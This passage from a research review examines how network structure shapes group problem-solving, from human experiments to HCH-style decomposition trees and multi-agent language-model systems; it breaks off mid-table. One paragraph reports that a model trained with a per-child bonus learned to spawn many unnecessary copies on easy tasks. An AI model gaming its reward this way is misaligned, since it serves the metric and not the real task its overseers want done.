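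This design separates two kinds of learning. If people adopt a right answer from their neighbours, they should improve from the first to the fifth attempt at the same question. If seeing right answers also teaches them to distrust their first thought, they should do better on their first attempt at the next question.

Correct answers spread in every network except the clustered one, but people did no better on their first attempt at later questions than people who had worked alone. For example, someone could change their answer from 10 cents to the correct 5 cents, then give the wrong answer of 24 days to the lily pad question. Rahwan and colleagues called this pattern an "unreflective copying bias".

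Each network had only one session, so the clustered network may have failed because of the people in it rather than its structure. With three questions and 20 people per session, the study could also have missed a small improvement in reasoning. At least some people probably checked the answers they saw instead of just copying them, since the tempting wrong answer could otherwise have spread. Checking is easy with the bat-and-ball problem, but people can confirm that 5 cents is right without working out why they said 10.

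A group whose members share only their answers can therefore do well on each question and still depend on the same few people to solve the next one. If those people leave, the others may be no better at solving such problems than when they started. Sharing the reasons for an answer might prevent this, but Rahwan and colleagues did not test a network that allowed it.

Reasons also matter for the current question when an answer is hard to check. In the game used by Shore and colleagues, players could not find out whether a registered answer was right, and those who copied more were more likely to copy wrong ones. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem-solving suggest that a lone member's success in persuading a mistaken majority depends on the strength of the argument, and that neither the member's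 confidence nor the correct answer by itself predicts it. A colleague who reports that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes should therefore send the calculation with the number. The same applies in a decomposition tree, where the solver above has to judge answers that others worked out.

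## Divided work, central coordinators and working groups

When people divide a job, a part that is good by itself may not fit the others. Two departments can each draw up a sensible timetable that needs the same room on Monday at ten. Nobody in such a group has a complete solution for the others to copy, so the theory of search on rugged landscapes does not apply directly. In a divided task, a link can mean either that one member's work affects another's or that one member can see or write to another. Two translators may make choices that affect each other's chapters without ever exchanging a message. Research on divided work often studies only the first kind of link or treats the two as one.

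### Parts that must differ

Kearns, Suri and Montfort, in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (2006), studied a very simple task of this kind. In each trial, 38 students each chose the colour of one point in a network. The group succeeded if everybody had a different colour from all their neighbours within five minutes. The students could not talk, and in most trials they saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. The task resembles room scheduling, where the points are events, the colours are rooms, and a link joins two events that overlap in time.

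The students always had the fewest colours that made a solution possible. Four of the six networks were based on a ring. The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links, so a few become hubs. Unsolved trials count as 300 seconds in the table's average times.

| Network | Colours | Most links per person | Average path length | Trials solved | Average time (seconds) |
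|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 9.76 | 5 of 6 | 144 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 4 | 5.63 | 7 of 7 | 121 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 7 | 3.34 | 6 of 6 | 66 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 19 | 2.31 | 7 of 7 | 41 |
| Hubs, two links per newcomer | 3 | 13 | 2.63 | 2 of 6 | 220 |
| Hubs, three links per newcomer | 4 | 22 | 2.08 | 4 of 6 | 155 |

In the ring-based networks, shorter paths led to faster solutions, even though extra links gave people more neighbours to differ from. With two colours, these networks have only two solutions, because one person's colour determines everyone else's. Swapping the colour names for every second person around the ring would turn the task into getting all 38 people to choose the same colour. These trials were therefore about reaching agreement, which is easier when information has to pass through fewer people.

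The numbers of links also explain why the leaders helped. The two leaders are linked to each other, and everyone else is linked to exactly one of them. Once the leaders have chosen different colours, the others only need to pick the colour their own leader doesn't have. A hub in the last two networks has a harder task, because its neighbours may already be using every available colour. But those networks also required more colours, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hubs.

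Seeing the whole network helped groups on the ring-based networks, but groups with a full view of a hub network failed in all four trials. Kearns and colleagues suggest that people had too much to take in, or neglected their own neighbours while watching distant ones.

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, had students work on the same 18 networks twice, once to choose a different colour from their neighbours and once to agree on one of nine colours. To build the networks, they started with a chain of six tightly linked groups of six students, then moved some of the links to random places, keeping the number of links the same. As the links became more random, agreeing got easier and differing got harder.

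In the agreement task, each tight group quickly settled on a colour and then spent most of the trial in a standoff with the other groups. Tight groups probably helped in the colouring task because nearly all the constraints were inside them, so each group could solve its own part almost independently. A random link lets a change in one place upset a solution elsewhere. The results suggest that a company should keep closely dependent work inside one team, but give its teams plenty of contact when they have to choose a common standard, such as a file format.

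### Learning from a joint result

On a colouring network, people can at least see which neighbour is causing a problem. In many jobs they see only that the joint result has become better or worse. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, studied this situation in a computer simulation, without human participants. Each agent's decision is a number between 0 and 1, and a link means that two agents' decisions affect each other's results. In every round, an agent does the following:

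1. It picks a random new value within a fixed distance of its current one.
2. It works out how its own subtask would score with the new value if its neighbours changed nothing.
3. If the score would rise, it switches, at the same time as all the other agents that expect an improvement.

Agents never see or copy each other's decisions. They can learn from their neighbours only because those decisions change the score.

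Problems can arise when several agents change their work at once. Suppose a dish needs four grams of salt and has two. The cook who makes the sauce and the cook who grills the fish both notice, and each adds two grams. Either addition alone would have been right, but together they bring the dish to six grams, which is as far off as before. If each had added half a gram, the dish would have three, and both could keep adjusting from there.

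This problem grows with the number of links. If each neighbour has a 20% chance of changing in a given round, the chance that none of them changes is 64% for an agent with two neighbours and 17% for an agent with eight. Large changes therefore cause errors more often in dense networks. When changes are small, the errors are small too, and dense networks improve faster because many agents adjust to each other at once.

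Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne simulated teams of 4, 9, 16 and 25 agents on 34 tasks, each a different mathematical function, in 18 networks. Averaged over the tasks, sparse networks did better by at most 3.4% when agents made large changes, and dense networks did better by at most 6.1% when agents made small refinements. With medium-sized changes, the network made no difference on 10 of the 34 tasks. Having any links at all helped on eight tasks and hurt on eight others, but nearly all of these 16 had formulas that weighted an agent's contribution by its number of neighbours, so part of the network's effect was built into the tasks.

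Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne found that decentralization was the network feature most likely to improve performance. They measured decentralization by members' average eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for members whose neighbours are themselves central. The average is highest when all members are equally central. For nine members, it is 0.33 in both a circle and an all-channel network and 0.30 in a wheel. Decentralization probably helps because, across a varied set of tasks, decentralized networks avoid the worst results of both very sparse and very dense ones.

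The practical advice drawn from this, to spread coordination duties evenly, goes beyond what the model shows. Its agents send no messages and coordinate nothing, so the result concerns how evenly dependencies are spread. Network features also accounted for only about 2.4% of the effects on performance, compared with about 50% for task features. A team that can redesign its task, for example by making the parts less dependent on each other, may gain more from that than from changing its network.

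### A centre that can listen

An experiment with people, the test of seven networks mentioned earlier, had almost the opposite result for centralization. In *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), groups of nine tried to solve a fictional murder online. Members could search for clues, send them to neighbours with a message, register an answer and see their neighbours' answers. For the first five minutes, the clues pointed to the wrong suspect. New clues then made it possible to identify the murderer, and after ten minutes another clue clearly ruled out the first suspect. The researchers counted how many members had the right answer after 15 minutes.

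The table shows the results from the 2019 draft by Shore and colleagues, with 30 groups for each network. The researchers assembled the no-contact groups afterwards from participants who could not see anyone else's answers.

| Network | Average number correct | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Core of three, two-way links | 4.4 | 4 |
| Core sees the others, but few see the core | 4.0 | 4 |
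| All-channel | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked teams of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| No contact | 3.2 | 3 |
| Others see the core, but the core sees few of them | 3.1 | 2.5 |

All-channel groups tended to be mostly right or mostly wrong, and in at least half of them no more than one person had the answer. Significantly fewer wheel groups did very poorly. Wheel groups also did better on average, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

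The wheel did well because its outer members saw only the hub's answer. They matched it only about 55% of the time, whereas a person in an all-channel group whose eight neighbours all agreed gave the same answer as them at least 85% of the time. Some outer members therefore dropped the first suspect when the new clues arrived, and the hub could see their answers. The hub was typically the third person to adopt the right answer. Of the outer members who were still wrong when the hub switched, 64% went on to get it right, compared with 29% when the hub had not yet switched.

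That sequence alone does not prove that the hub spread the answer, because some groups may have been better at the puzzle. The one-way networks are a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random. When the core could see few of the outer members, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 51% with two-way links, and the whole group did no better than people without contact. When information flowed mainly inwards, the core was right 49% of the time but could not pass the answer on to everyone. These groups averaged 4.0, which was not significantly worse than with two-way links. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the core needs to receive information from the outer members than that it needs to send information to them.

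*Controlling replication via the belief system in multi-unit organizations* (2022) fits this explanation. In its simulation of organizations with several units, star and line networks performed worse than networks without a centre, because the central units could not see their peers' decisions and learned nothing from them.

These results are hard to reconcile with Shaw's review, in which centralized groups were never faster on complex problems, but the hub's job was different. In the arithmetic experiments, the person at the hub had to assemble everyone's facts and could become overloaded. In the murder mystery, outer members could search for clues and reach a conclusion themselves, so the person at the hub could choose among finished answers. The people at the hub were also placed there by chance and had no authority. A real manager might defend an earlier conclusion, and staff might hesitate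 to contradict it.

### Wikipedia's working groups

Evidence from groups outside the laboratory is scarcer and harder to interpret. Platt and Romero (2018), in *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects*, analysed groups of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on a common theme. They linked each editor to those who later edited the same article. A link means the later editor could have seen the earlier one's work, but the two may never have communicated directly.

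Performance was the share of a project's articles that Wikipedia's editors had recognized as "good" or "featured", its two highest marks. Efficiency measured how little work it took to raise an article's grade:

efficiency = 1 / (average number of revisions per grade gained)

Suppose one article needs 40 revisions to rise one grade to B, and another needs 60 to rise two grades to B. The second took 30 revisions per grade, so the average is 35 and the project's efficiency is 1/35. This measure is unrelated to path length. Projects also grade their own articles, so a project with lenient standards can look efficient.

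Projects whose editors had fewer contacts tended to have higher performance and efficiency. An average number of contacts one standard deviation lower went with performance 0.7 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for features such as the numbers of articles, editors and revisions. Shorter paths also went with better performance. Projects where a few editors had far more contacts than the rest performed worse in the main analysis, but the direction of this association varied across Platt and Romero's alternative analyses, so it is weak evidence for decentralization.

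None of this shows that reducing editors' contacts would improve articles. A project about lighthouses may attract a few devoted specialists, while a project about football attracts thousands of casual editors and many disputes. The specialists' dedication could then explain both their small network and their good articles. The way links arise is also a problem, because one article with 100 editors can give each of them 99 contacts, whether or not they cooperate. Platt and Romero describe their analysis as purely correlational.

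They also simulated editors who each cared about part of a shared solution and settled differences by majority vote. More contacts slowed these groups down, as on Wikipedia, but slightly improved their final results, whereas on Wikipedia more contacts went with worse final results. If the contacts caused those worse results, this model does not explain why.

### Comparing divided work with pooling and search

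In simulations of both search and divided work, sparse networks are better for finding something new and dense ones for quick improvement, but for different reasons. In Lazer and Friedman's model, dense networks hinder discovery because agents copy each other and lose their variety. In Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne's model, agents cannot copy, and dense networks hinder discovery because neighbours change their parts at the same time. The remedies should therefore differ. Breaks from contact protect variety in a search task, but they would not stop two cooks from salting the same dish. Taking turns would, because each cook could taste the dish after the other's change, but the work would take longer.

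The evidence on centralization conflicts even within one kind of task. In the experiments with mottled marbles, wheel groups struggled to agree on names. Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt (2023), in *Shared language in the team network-performance association*, studied this problem in 77 teams that had to identify abstract shapes over 15 trials. Centralized teams again took longer to develop a shared vocabulary, but it improved their accuracy more than it did for decentralized teams. A fully connected team may adopt "bunny" at once, although the word fits three of the six shapes. In a centralized team, outer members can keep trying other names until somebody suggests a more distinctive one. Teams in networks that combined centralized and decentralized features did best. They developed a vocabulary as fast as decentralized teams and gained as much from it as centralized ones.

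A team can also change its structure as its work changes. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* describes 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation, some of which switched between centralized and decentralized decision-making. Teams found it harder to centralize than to decentralize, and those that centralized became less adaptable without becoming more efficient. A team that is unsure how much central direction it needs therefore has some reason to start with a coordinator and decentralize later.

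## Trees of subquestions and richer structures

A decomposition tree is an extreme form of divided work, because solvers whose parts of the problem affect each other often have no direct link. When one solver asks subquestions and others answer them, we can call the first solver the parent and the others its children, who are siblings of one another.

### HCH

The best-known description of such a tree is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person, Hugh, who can question a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano first published the idea in 2016 as a precise way to define a person's "enlightened judgment". He thought it had plenty of problems but knew of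 nothing better. Nobody could build HCH itself, but a program that predicts what the person would say could stand in for the copies.

Like the solvers in Ought's version, each copy sees only its own question and the answers to its subquestions, not its parent's question, its siblings' questions or the work behind the answers it receives.

The copies must answer some questions themselves. If Hugh always passed his question on unchanged, there would be an endless chain of copies, none of which did any work. The definition also wouldn't determine the answer, because if every copy repeats what the next one says, they could all say "yes" or all say "no". Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever he can and splitting the rest into smaller questions.

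People disagree about how much such a tree could achieve. A commenter on Christiano's post asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. This tree would have about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work between them. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could refer to large documents without copying them out. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day, which is all anyone in the tree has, is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

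### Links and distances

Suppose each solver asks three subquestions and there are three levels below the top. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 solvers and 39 links. Two solvers at the bottom of different main branches are six links apart. Linking everyone directly would take 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 links. The table also includes two compromises: links between siblings, and a notebook that everyone can read and write in.

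| Structure | Links | Longest distance | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 39 | 6 | 4.36 |
| Tree with links between siblings | 78 | 5 | 3.49 |
| Tree with a shared notebook | 79 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 780 | 1 | 1 |

Linking siblings doubles the number of links but does little for solvers in different branches. The notebook needs only one more link than the sibling design and puts everyone within two steps of everyone else. However, each solver then has up to 39 other people's notes to read. A supervisor also has a harder time tracing what influenced an answer, because anyone's notes could have done so. In the plain tree, outside influence can reach a solver only through their parent and children.

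### A multiplication and a crossword

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* splits 351 × 5019 into subquestions. The solver at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. The third part, 1 × 5019, needs no subquestion. The solver then asks for the sum of the three numbers and gets 1,761,669. The two multiplications don't depend on each other, so two people can do them at the same time without knowing what the results are for.

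Now take two crossing crossword entries that share their first letter. One clue is "big cat" (four letters) and the other is "card game" (five letters). The parent gives each clue to a different child:

1. The children answer LION and WHIST, which start with different letters.
2. The parent keeps LION and asks for a card game that starts with L. The child can't think of one.
3. The parent asks for a big cat that does not start with L and gets PUMA.
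4. The parent asks for a card game that starts with P and gets POKER.

This requires the parent to write five questions and read five answers. In HCH, each question also goes to a fresh copy who knows nothing about the earlier attempts, so the parent has to include every restriction in the question. If the children could write to each other, one could say "mine starts with L or P" and the other could reply "then P".

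The parent could save trips by asking each child for every possible answer and comparing the lists. This works for two entries, but 30 entries with three candidates each allow about 206 trillion combinations. Crossing letters rule out most of them, but someone has to compare the candidates. The parent could also give both clues to one child, for the same reason that it helps to keep closely dependent work inside one team.

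### Adding to the tree

Ought considers several ways to combine the work of many people who each have 15 minutes. Some change who is linked to whom, and others change what a link can carry.

The simplest is iteration, in which each person continues from the notes of the one before. For three people, this gives

answer = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where H is a person's 15 minutes of work, x is the problem, the number says how many turns remain, and the last item is the previous person's notes. The network is a chain in which messages travel one way. It allows any amount of total working time, but each person must be able to read the notes and still have time to add to them, and nobody can ask an earlier person what a note means.

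Recursion, in which people ask subquestions, turns the chain into a tree. Several people can then work at once, but it becomes harder to limit each person to 15 minutes. If the parent's clock keeps running while the children work, the whole tree has only 15 minutes. If it stops, the parent has extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the parent's notes to a new person when the answers arrive, so each position in the tree becomes a short chain of people.

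Pointers let people refer to data without looking at it. If a parent asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the child sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open either number or pass it on unread. The same links can then carry much more information, so a tree of people who each read very little can sort a list of a million items. With recursion or iteration, pointers make any computation possible. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result for language models. Every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and using it can exponentially reduce how much text a model must have in view at once. Finding a good decomposition is still the hard part. Pointers also make the work harder to supervise, because a short message may refer to a whole book that its sender never opened.

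Follow-up messages lead to what Christiano calls strong HCH. A solver who has asked a child for the size of an American football field can then ask, "What about a soccer field?" Solvers can also send each other pointers to other solvers, so the parent in the crossword example could put the two children in touch, and the network no longer has to be a tree. The drawback is that an answer now depends on a whole conversation instead of a single question. Ought's design limits this dependence by creating a new version of a solver with every message and keeping the old ones, so one person's conversation cannot affect the version that someone else is talking to. People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so in practice a new person would have to read the record and continue from there.

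Under plain recursion, an answer is final once it has been sent. With persistent workspaces, each solver's question, notes and answer stay open, and people keep making small improvements to them. An answer may start as "I don't know". When someone changes an answer, the system marks the parent's workspace as out of date so that somebody will revise it. Rewording a subquestion does the same to the child's workspace. The links still form a tree, but corrections can now travel along them repeatedly. It is harder to decide which workspace to work on next, how to divide the remaining time, and when the work is finished.

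Finally, reflection gives a solver a pointer to the whole computation. The solver could ask, for example, whether any part of it searched through more than a million possibilities. If the pointer also covers the workspaces above, a solver working on a subquestion who is unsure whether to answer in square metres can look up what the answer is for. Each solver in effect gets a read-only link to all the others, which could reveal mistakes that can't be seen from any single position. But Ought points out that understanding a large computation in small pieces may be as hard as solving a complex problem that way.

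Separate branches may also repeat each other's work. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times because the lemma was useful in many places. A system can avoid this by storing every response and reusing it when the same question comes up, but then one wrong response can reach every branch that reuses it.

### Applying the network findings to trees

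None of the experiments described so far tested a tree of isolated subquestions, so applying their results to one is a matter of argument.

Siblings in a tree never see each other's answers, so they cannot converge early by copying, the way Lazer and Friedman's well-connected agents did. If a parent gives several children the same search problem, they work as a nominal group, and the parent can keep the best result. They may still agree too soon, for example because they think alike or because the parent's wording suggests an answer. Siblings also miss the benefits of copying. They can combine the best parts of their solutions, as people did in the route experiment, only if the parent notices which parts are worth passing on.

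A parent, like the hub of a small wheel, can become saturated, especially if it has many children who depend on each other. Dependencies between main branches are worse because those messages have to go through the top. Suppose each of the 27 solvers at the bottom of the 40-person tree has one fact for each of the 18 bottom solvers in the other main branches. The person at the top would have to relay 486 messages in a 15-minute turn, with less than two seconds for each. Solvers in the middle layers could condense the messages, but they may not know which facts matter. A parent's load is much lower if its children can reach conclusions independently, as the outer members did in the murder mystery.

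A bad first split is also hard to undo. Suppose a shop's sales have fallen, and the solver at the top asks about prices, advertising and competitors. If the real cause is a broken payment page, the solvers below can answer all three questions correctly and the final answer will still be wrong. None of them knows the original question, so none can object to the split. Ought suggested first asking what approach to take, then asking someone to carry it out. This lets solvers put more work into choosing the split, but the solver at the top still has to recognize a good approach.

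Errors accumulate as the tree grows. If 40 solvers are each right 98% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and every answer matters, the final answer is right only 45% of the time. If parents catch nine out of ten mistakes and get them corrected, this rises to about 92%. The value of a tree therefore depends heavily on demonstrability, since a parent who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will pass mistakes on.

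Some final answers don't depend on every part, though. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studied this for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result. Suppose one debater claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support a conclusion. If the debater says that 66 do and the claim of a majority is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the claim. If the debater says that only 50 do, being wrong about a single paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the chance of finding that paper falls to one in 50.

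Li and colleagues proposed that a debater who relies on such a fragile argument should lose. If each step has a one in four chance of exposing a false claim, finding the flaw in a three-level tree takes roughly 4³ = 64 attempts, while checking every claim at the bottom would mean checking nearly a million (99³). The number of attempts still quadruples with each level, and no method that treats human judgments as a black box can do fundamentally better. Someone splitting a question should therefore prefer several lines of evidence that can each tolerate a mistake over one long argument in which every step must hold.

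### Trials with people

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with trees of seven to ten people, who mostly answered reading comprehension questions from an American university entrance test. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the short time limits had made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters, might work better. It also introduced "oracles", people with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, but that the hardest part of factored cognition was probably still to come.

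In a second project, called Relay, Ought tried iteration instead. Participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four, or one per almost 12 hours of work. Each puzzle got an average of only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five. The result shows that getting a chain of strangers to finish a puzzle is difficult. It looks extremely inefficient compared with one person working straight through, but with chains this short, it doesn't show how much efficiency is lost at each handover.

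The most informative trial tested whether people can judge an argument piece by piece. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews and make claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. For each claim, the expert built a tree of subclaims supported by short quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

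The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

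Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the trees helped only a little. They were not clearly better than quotations without subclaims. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, precision with subclaims fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, which can lead them to reject sound arguments when every step must pass. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, they accept all four steps of a sound argument only 66% of the time.

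Judges working in isolation can miss important evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant this as a comment on their maturity. Several remarks in the review together made it clear that the characters were older, but no short quotation did so alone. The judges needed to combine these remarks, and the tree gave them no way to do it. In eight of the nine cases in which judges wrongly accepted a claim under the second rule, they had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. Missing evidence is much harder to notice than an error when a judge sees only one step.

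The experiment's results may not apply to arguments in general. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. Larger trees might convey indirect evidence better, but they would also have more steps where judges could go wrong.

### Trials with language models

Language models make larger trees practical. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025), one model, Llama 3 70B, splits problems, solves the smallest parts and merges the answers. A subproblem can also use the answer to a sibling subproblem. To find who is married to the brother of the Sultan of Brunei, the model writes three subquestions: who the Sultan is, who the brother of {P-1} is, and who is married to {P-2}. The labels in braces stand for earlier answers, which a scheduler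 fills in before sending the next question.

The extra links make the tree a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. Each link between siblings carries a single finished answer, so a supervisor can still follow it easily. But these links cannot represent the crossword, whose two entries depend on each other. The model would have to solve one entry first and copy the shared letter into the other, and someone would have to start again if nothing fitted.

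Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested their method of splitting problems on two simple tasks, with 100 problems at each of six sizes. The first task, picking out a particular letter from every word in a list, splits into independent parts. The second, replacing each word with its length and then reversing the list, has dependent steps. They compared splitting with solving the whole problem step by step several times and choosing the most consistent answer, using a similar amount of computation. With general-purpose examples in the prompt, splitting did better only when the list was long enough. The threshold was somewhere between 10 and 20 words for the letter task and between five and seven for the length task.

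The table shows how often each kind of step succeeded on the letter task with the same general-purpose examples.

| Words in the list | Splits | Merges | Smallest parts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 81% | 90% | 11% |

On the longest lists, every kind of step was still right at least 81% of the time, but the final answer was right only 11% of the time. We should expect this when many steps must all succeed, since 21 steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed about 11% of the time. With examples from the letter task itself, the final answer was right 45% of the time at 90 words.

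Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also derived a condition for when splitting can help. The chance of splitting correctly times the chance of merging correctly must be higher than the chance of solving the whole problem directly. On lists of five words, this product is 0.96, so splitting cannot help a model that already solves more than 96% of them directly. The condition assumes that a wrong part always spoils the result, but the model sometimes noticed during a merge that a part made no sense, such as a request to reverse a list that was missing, and solved the whole problem directly. A plausible wrong letter is harder to spot than a mistake of this kind.

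The model in these trials had not been trained to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to work at every position in a tree and to decide when to launch a copy of itself. One of their tasks was to craft items in an invented world, where each ingredient may itself need crafting. The training recipes were four to six levels deep, and the test recipes were seven to nine. The trees solved 88% of the test tasks, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone, even though the lone model had enough room for the whole task. On the hard tasks that both solved, the trees took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times as fast, because many copies worked at once.

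On research questions that required searching the web, the trees answered 40% of 50 questions and the lone model 24%, but on questions that both answered, the trees took about 18 times as long. Each search depended on the result of the one before, so only 1.6% of the copies ran in parallel, compared with 83.9% in the crafting task. A tree can therefore still help when the parts of a problem depend on each other, but it loses its speed advantage.

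A badly chosen training reward can also distort a tree. When Gandhi and colleagues gave the model a bonus for every child that succeeded, it learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate on the main task eventually collapsed. A bonus based on the share of children that succeeded avoided this.

Other recent systems also try to fit the structure to the dependencies. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tells a model to map the dependencies, then solve the problem layer by layer, copying earlier answers into each new question. *AdaptOrch* (2026) describes a system that rates how strongly each subtask depends on others, uses the ratings to choose how agents work together, and chooses again if their results cannot be combined. In *TaReD* (2026), children work in order, and the parent can repair or replace the plan if one fails. On the crossword, such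 a parent could give up on LION as soon as a child failed to find a card game starting with L, but it would still have to pass every letter between the children itself.

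## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

Comparing a tree of agents with a single model shows whether delegating helps, but not whether another arrangement of links would work better. Testing that requires keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only who sees whose work, which few researchers have done with language models.

### The oil game with sixteen copies

Hao He, Chris Kuhlman and Xinwei Deng ran Mason and Watts's oil game with language-model agents. Their paper, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, also contains the re-analysis of the human games. Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to run, replaced the 16 people and played 15-round games on the same eight networks. The original maps are not public, so the researchers generated 60 new ones at three levels of difficulty.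 The hardest maps had one peak worth 100 points and eight lower peaks worth 70 to 85. The agents played each map once on each network, for a total of 480 games.

In every round, each copy received a new prompt listing all the points that it and its three neighbours had tried, with their scores. Each copy was told that it was one agent in a network and should maximize its own total. The prompt contained no advice about the first move, and the copies chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of 7,680 first moves.

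A single player loses nothing by starting in the centre, but when all 16 players start there, the group learns the value of one point instead of 16. On the hardest maps, about 5% of points are worth 80 or more. The chance that at least one of 16 random points is worth that much is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, compared with roughly 5% if everyone starts in the same place.

The researchers then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a random first move. This raised the average score per round by 9.44 points. By comparison, the estimated difference between the networks with the shortest and longest paths was less than 3 points for every kind of artificial player they tested.

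With random starts, groups in networks with short paths did significantly better. Each additional link of average path length lowered the score by 1.37 points, or about 2.3 points across the full range. With the default prompt, the slope was only 0.41 points and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the shared start cancelled the effect of the network is weak, because the two slopes, treated as independent estimates, are only about 1.8 standard errors apart, even by the more precise of the two published calculations.

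Path length made no significant difference to scores in the last round with either prompt. The advantage of short paths came from the early rounds, before the copies had gathered in one place. The effect of path length also did not change significantly with difficulty, so these games do not support Lazer and Friedman's prediction that long paths help on rugged landscapes.

### Copying without much benefit

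The researchers also tested two programs designed for this kind of search. Each fits a statistical model to the points that it and its neighbours have tried, then chooses the most promising point. The table compares them with the language models and people. The human games used different maps, so the sizes of people's slopes can't be compared with those of the language models or the programs.

| | Copies, default start | Copies, random start | Search programs | People |
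|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per extra link of path length | −0.41 | −1.37 | −0.99 and −1.26 | −4.65 |
| Choices that count as copying | 77% | 86% | 74% and 75% | 54% |
| Correlation between copying and score | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Average distance between members in the last round | 2 to 3 cells | 2 to 3 cells | 2 to 3 cells | 10 cells |

As in the human games, a choice counts as copying if it is within three cells of a neighbour's previous one. Once all the members of a group are two or three cells apart, almost any choice they make meets this definition, so the high copying rates partly measure how early the groups converged.

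The correlations are more informative. When squared, they show that copying is associated with about 6% of the variation in scores among the default language-model copies, 18% among those with random starts, 48% among people and more than 75% among the search programs. The language models apparently moved towards their neighbours without giving enough weight to those neighbours' scores.

The language models also found the best region less often than the search programs did. Depending on difficulty, someone in the group reached a score of at least 99 in 25% to 54% of games when the language models had the default start, 62% to 76% when they had random starts, and 91% to 99% when search programs played instead. The programs saw the same neighbours' results as the language models, so the networks carried enough information for a much better search. However, the programs were built for maps like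 these and could not be used for tasks such as writing a report.

All of these results come from one model, one prompt template and one kind of task, and a newer model might not start in the centre. It is also easier to ask for a random first move on a map than in most work. A team of agents designing software would need another method, such as assigning each agent a different approach.

### Five ways to organize a team

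Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks closer to the ones that companies give to agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in teams of up to four agents, and compared five arrangements:

- **Single:** One agent does everything.
- **Independent:** Agents work separately, and a final step puts their outputs together without comparing them.
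- **Centralized:** A coordinator divides the work among the others, who report only to it. This is a wheel.
- **Decentralized:** All agents exchange messages with all the others in several rounds of debate. This is an all-channel network.
- **Hybrid:** A wheel with some direct links between the outer agents.

Each of the 260 configurations combined a model, an arrangement and one of six sets of tasks. Within each set, all arrangements had the same prompts, tools and limit on the total number of steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agents' average success rate and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

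| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
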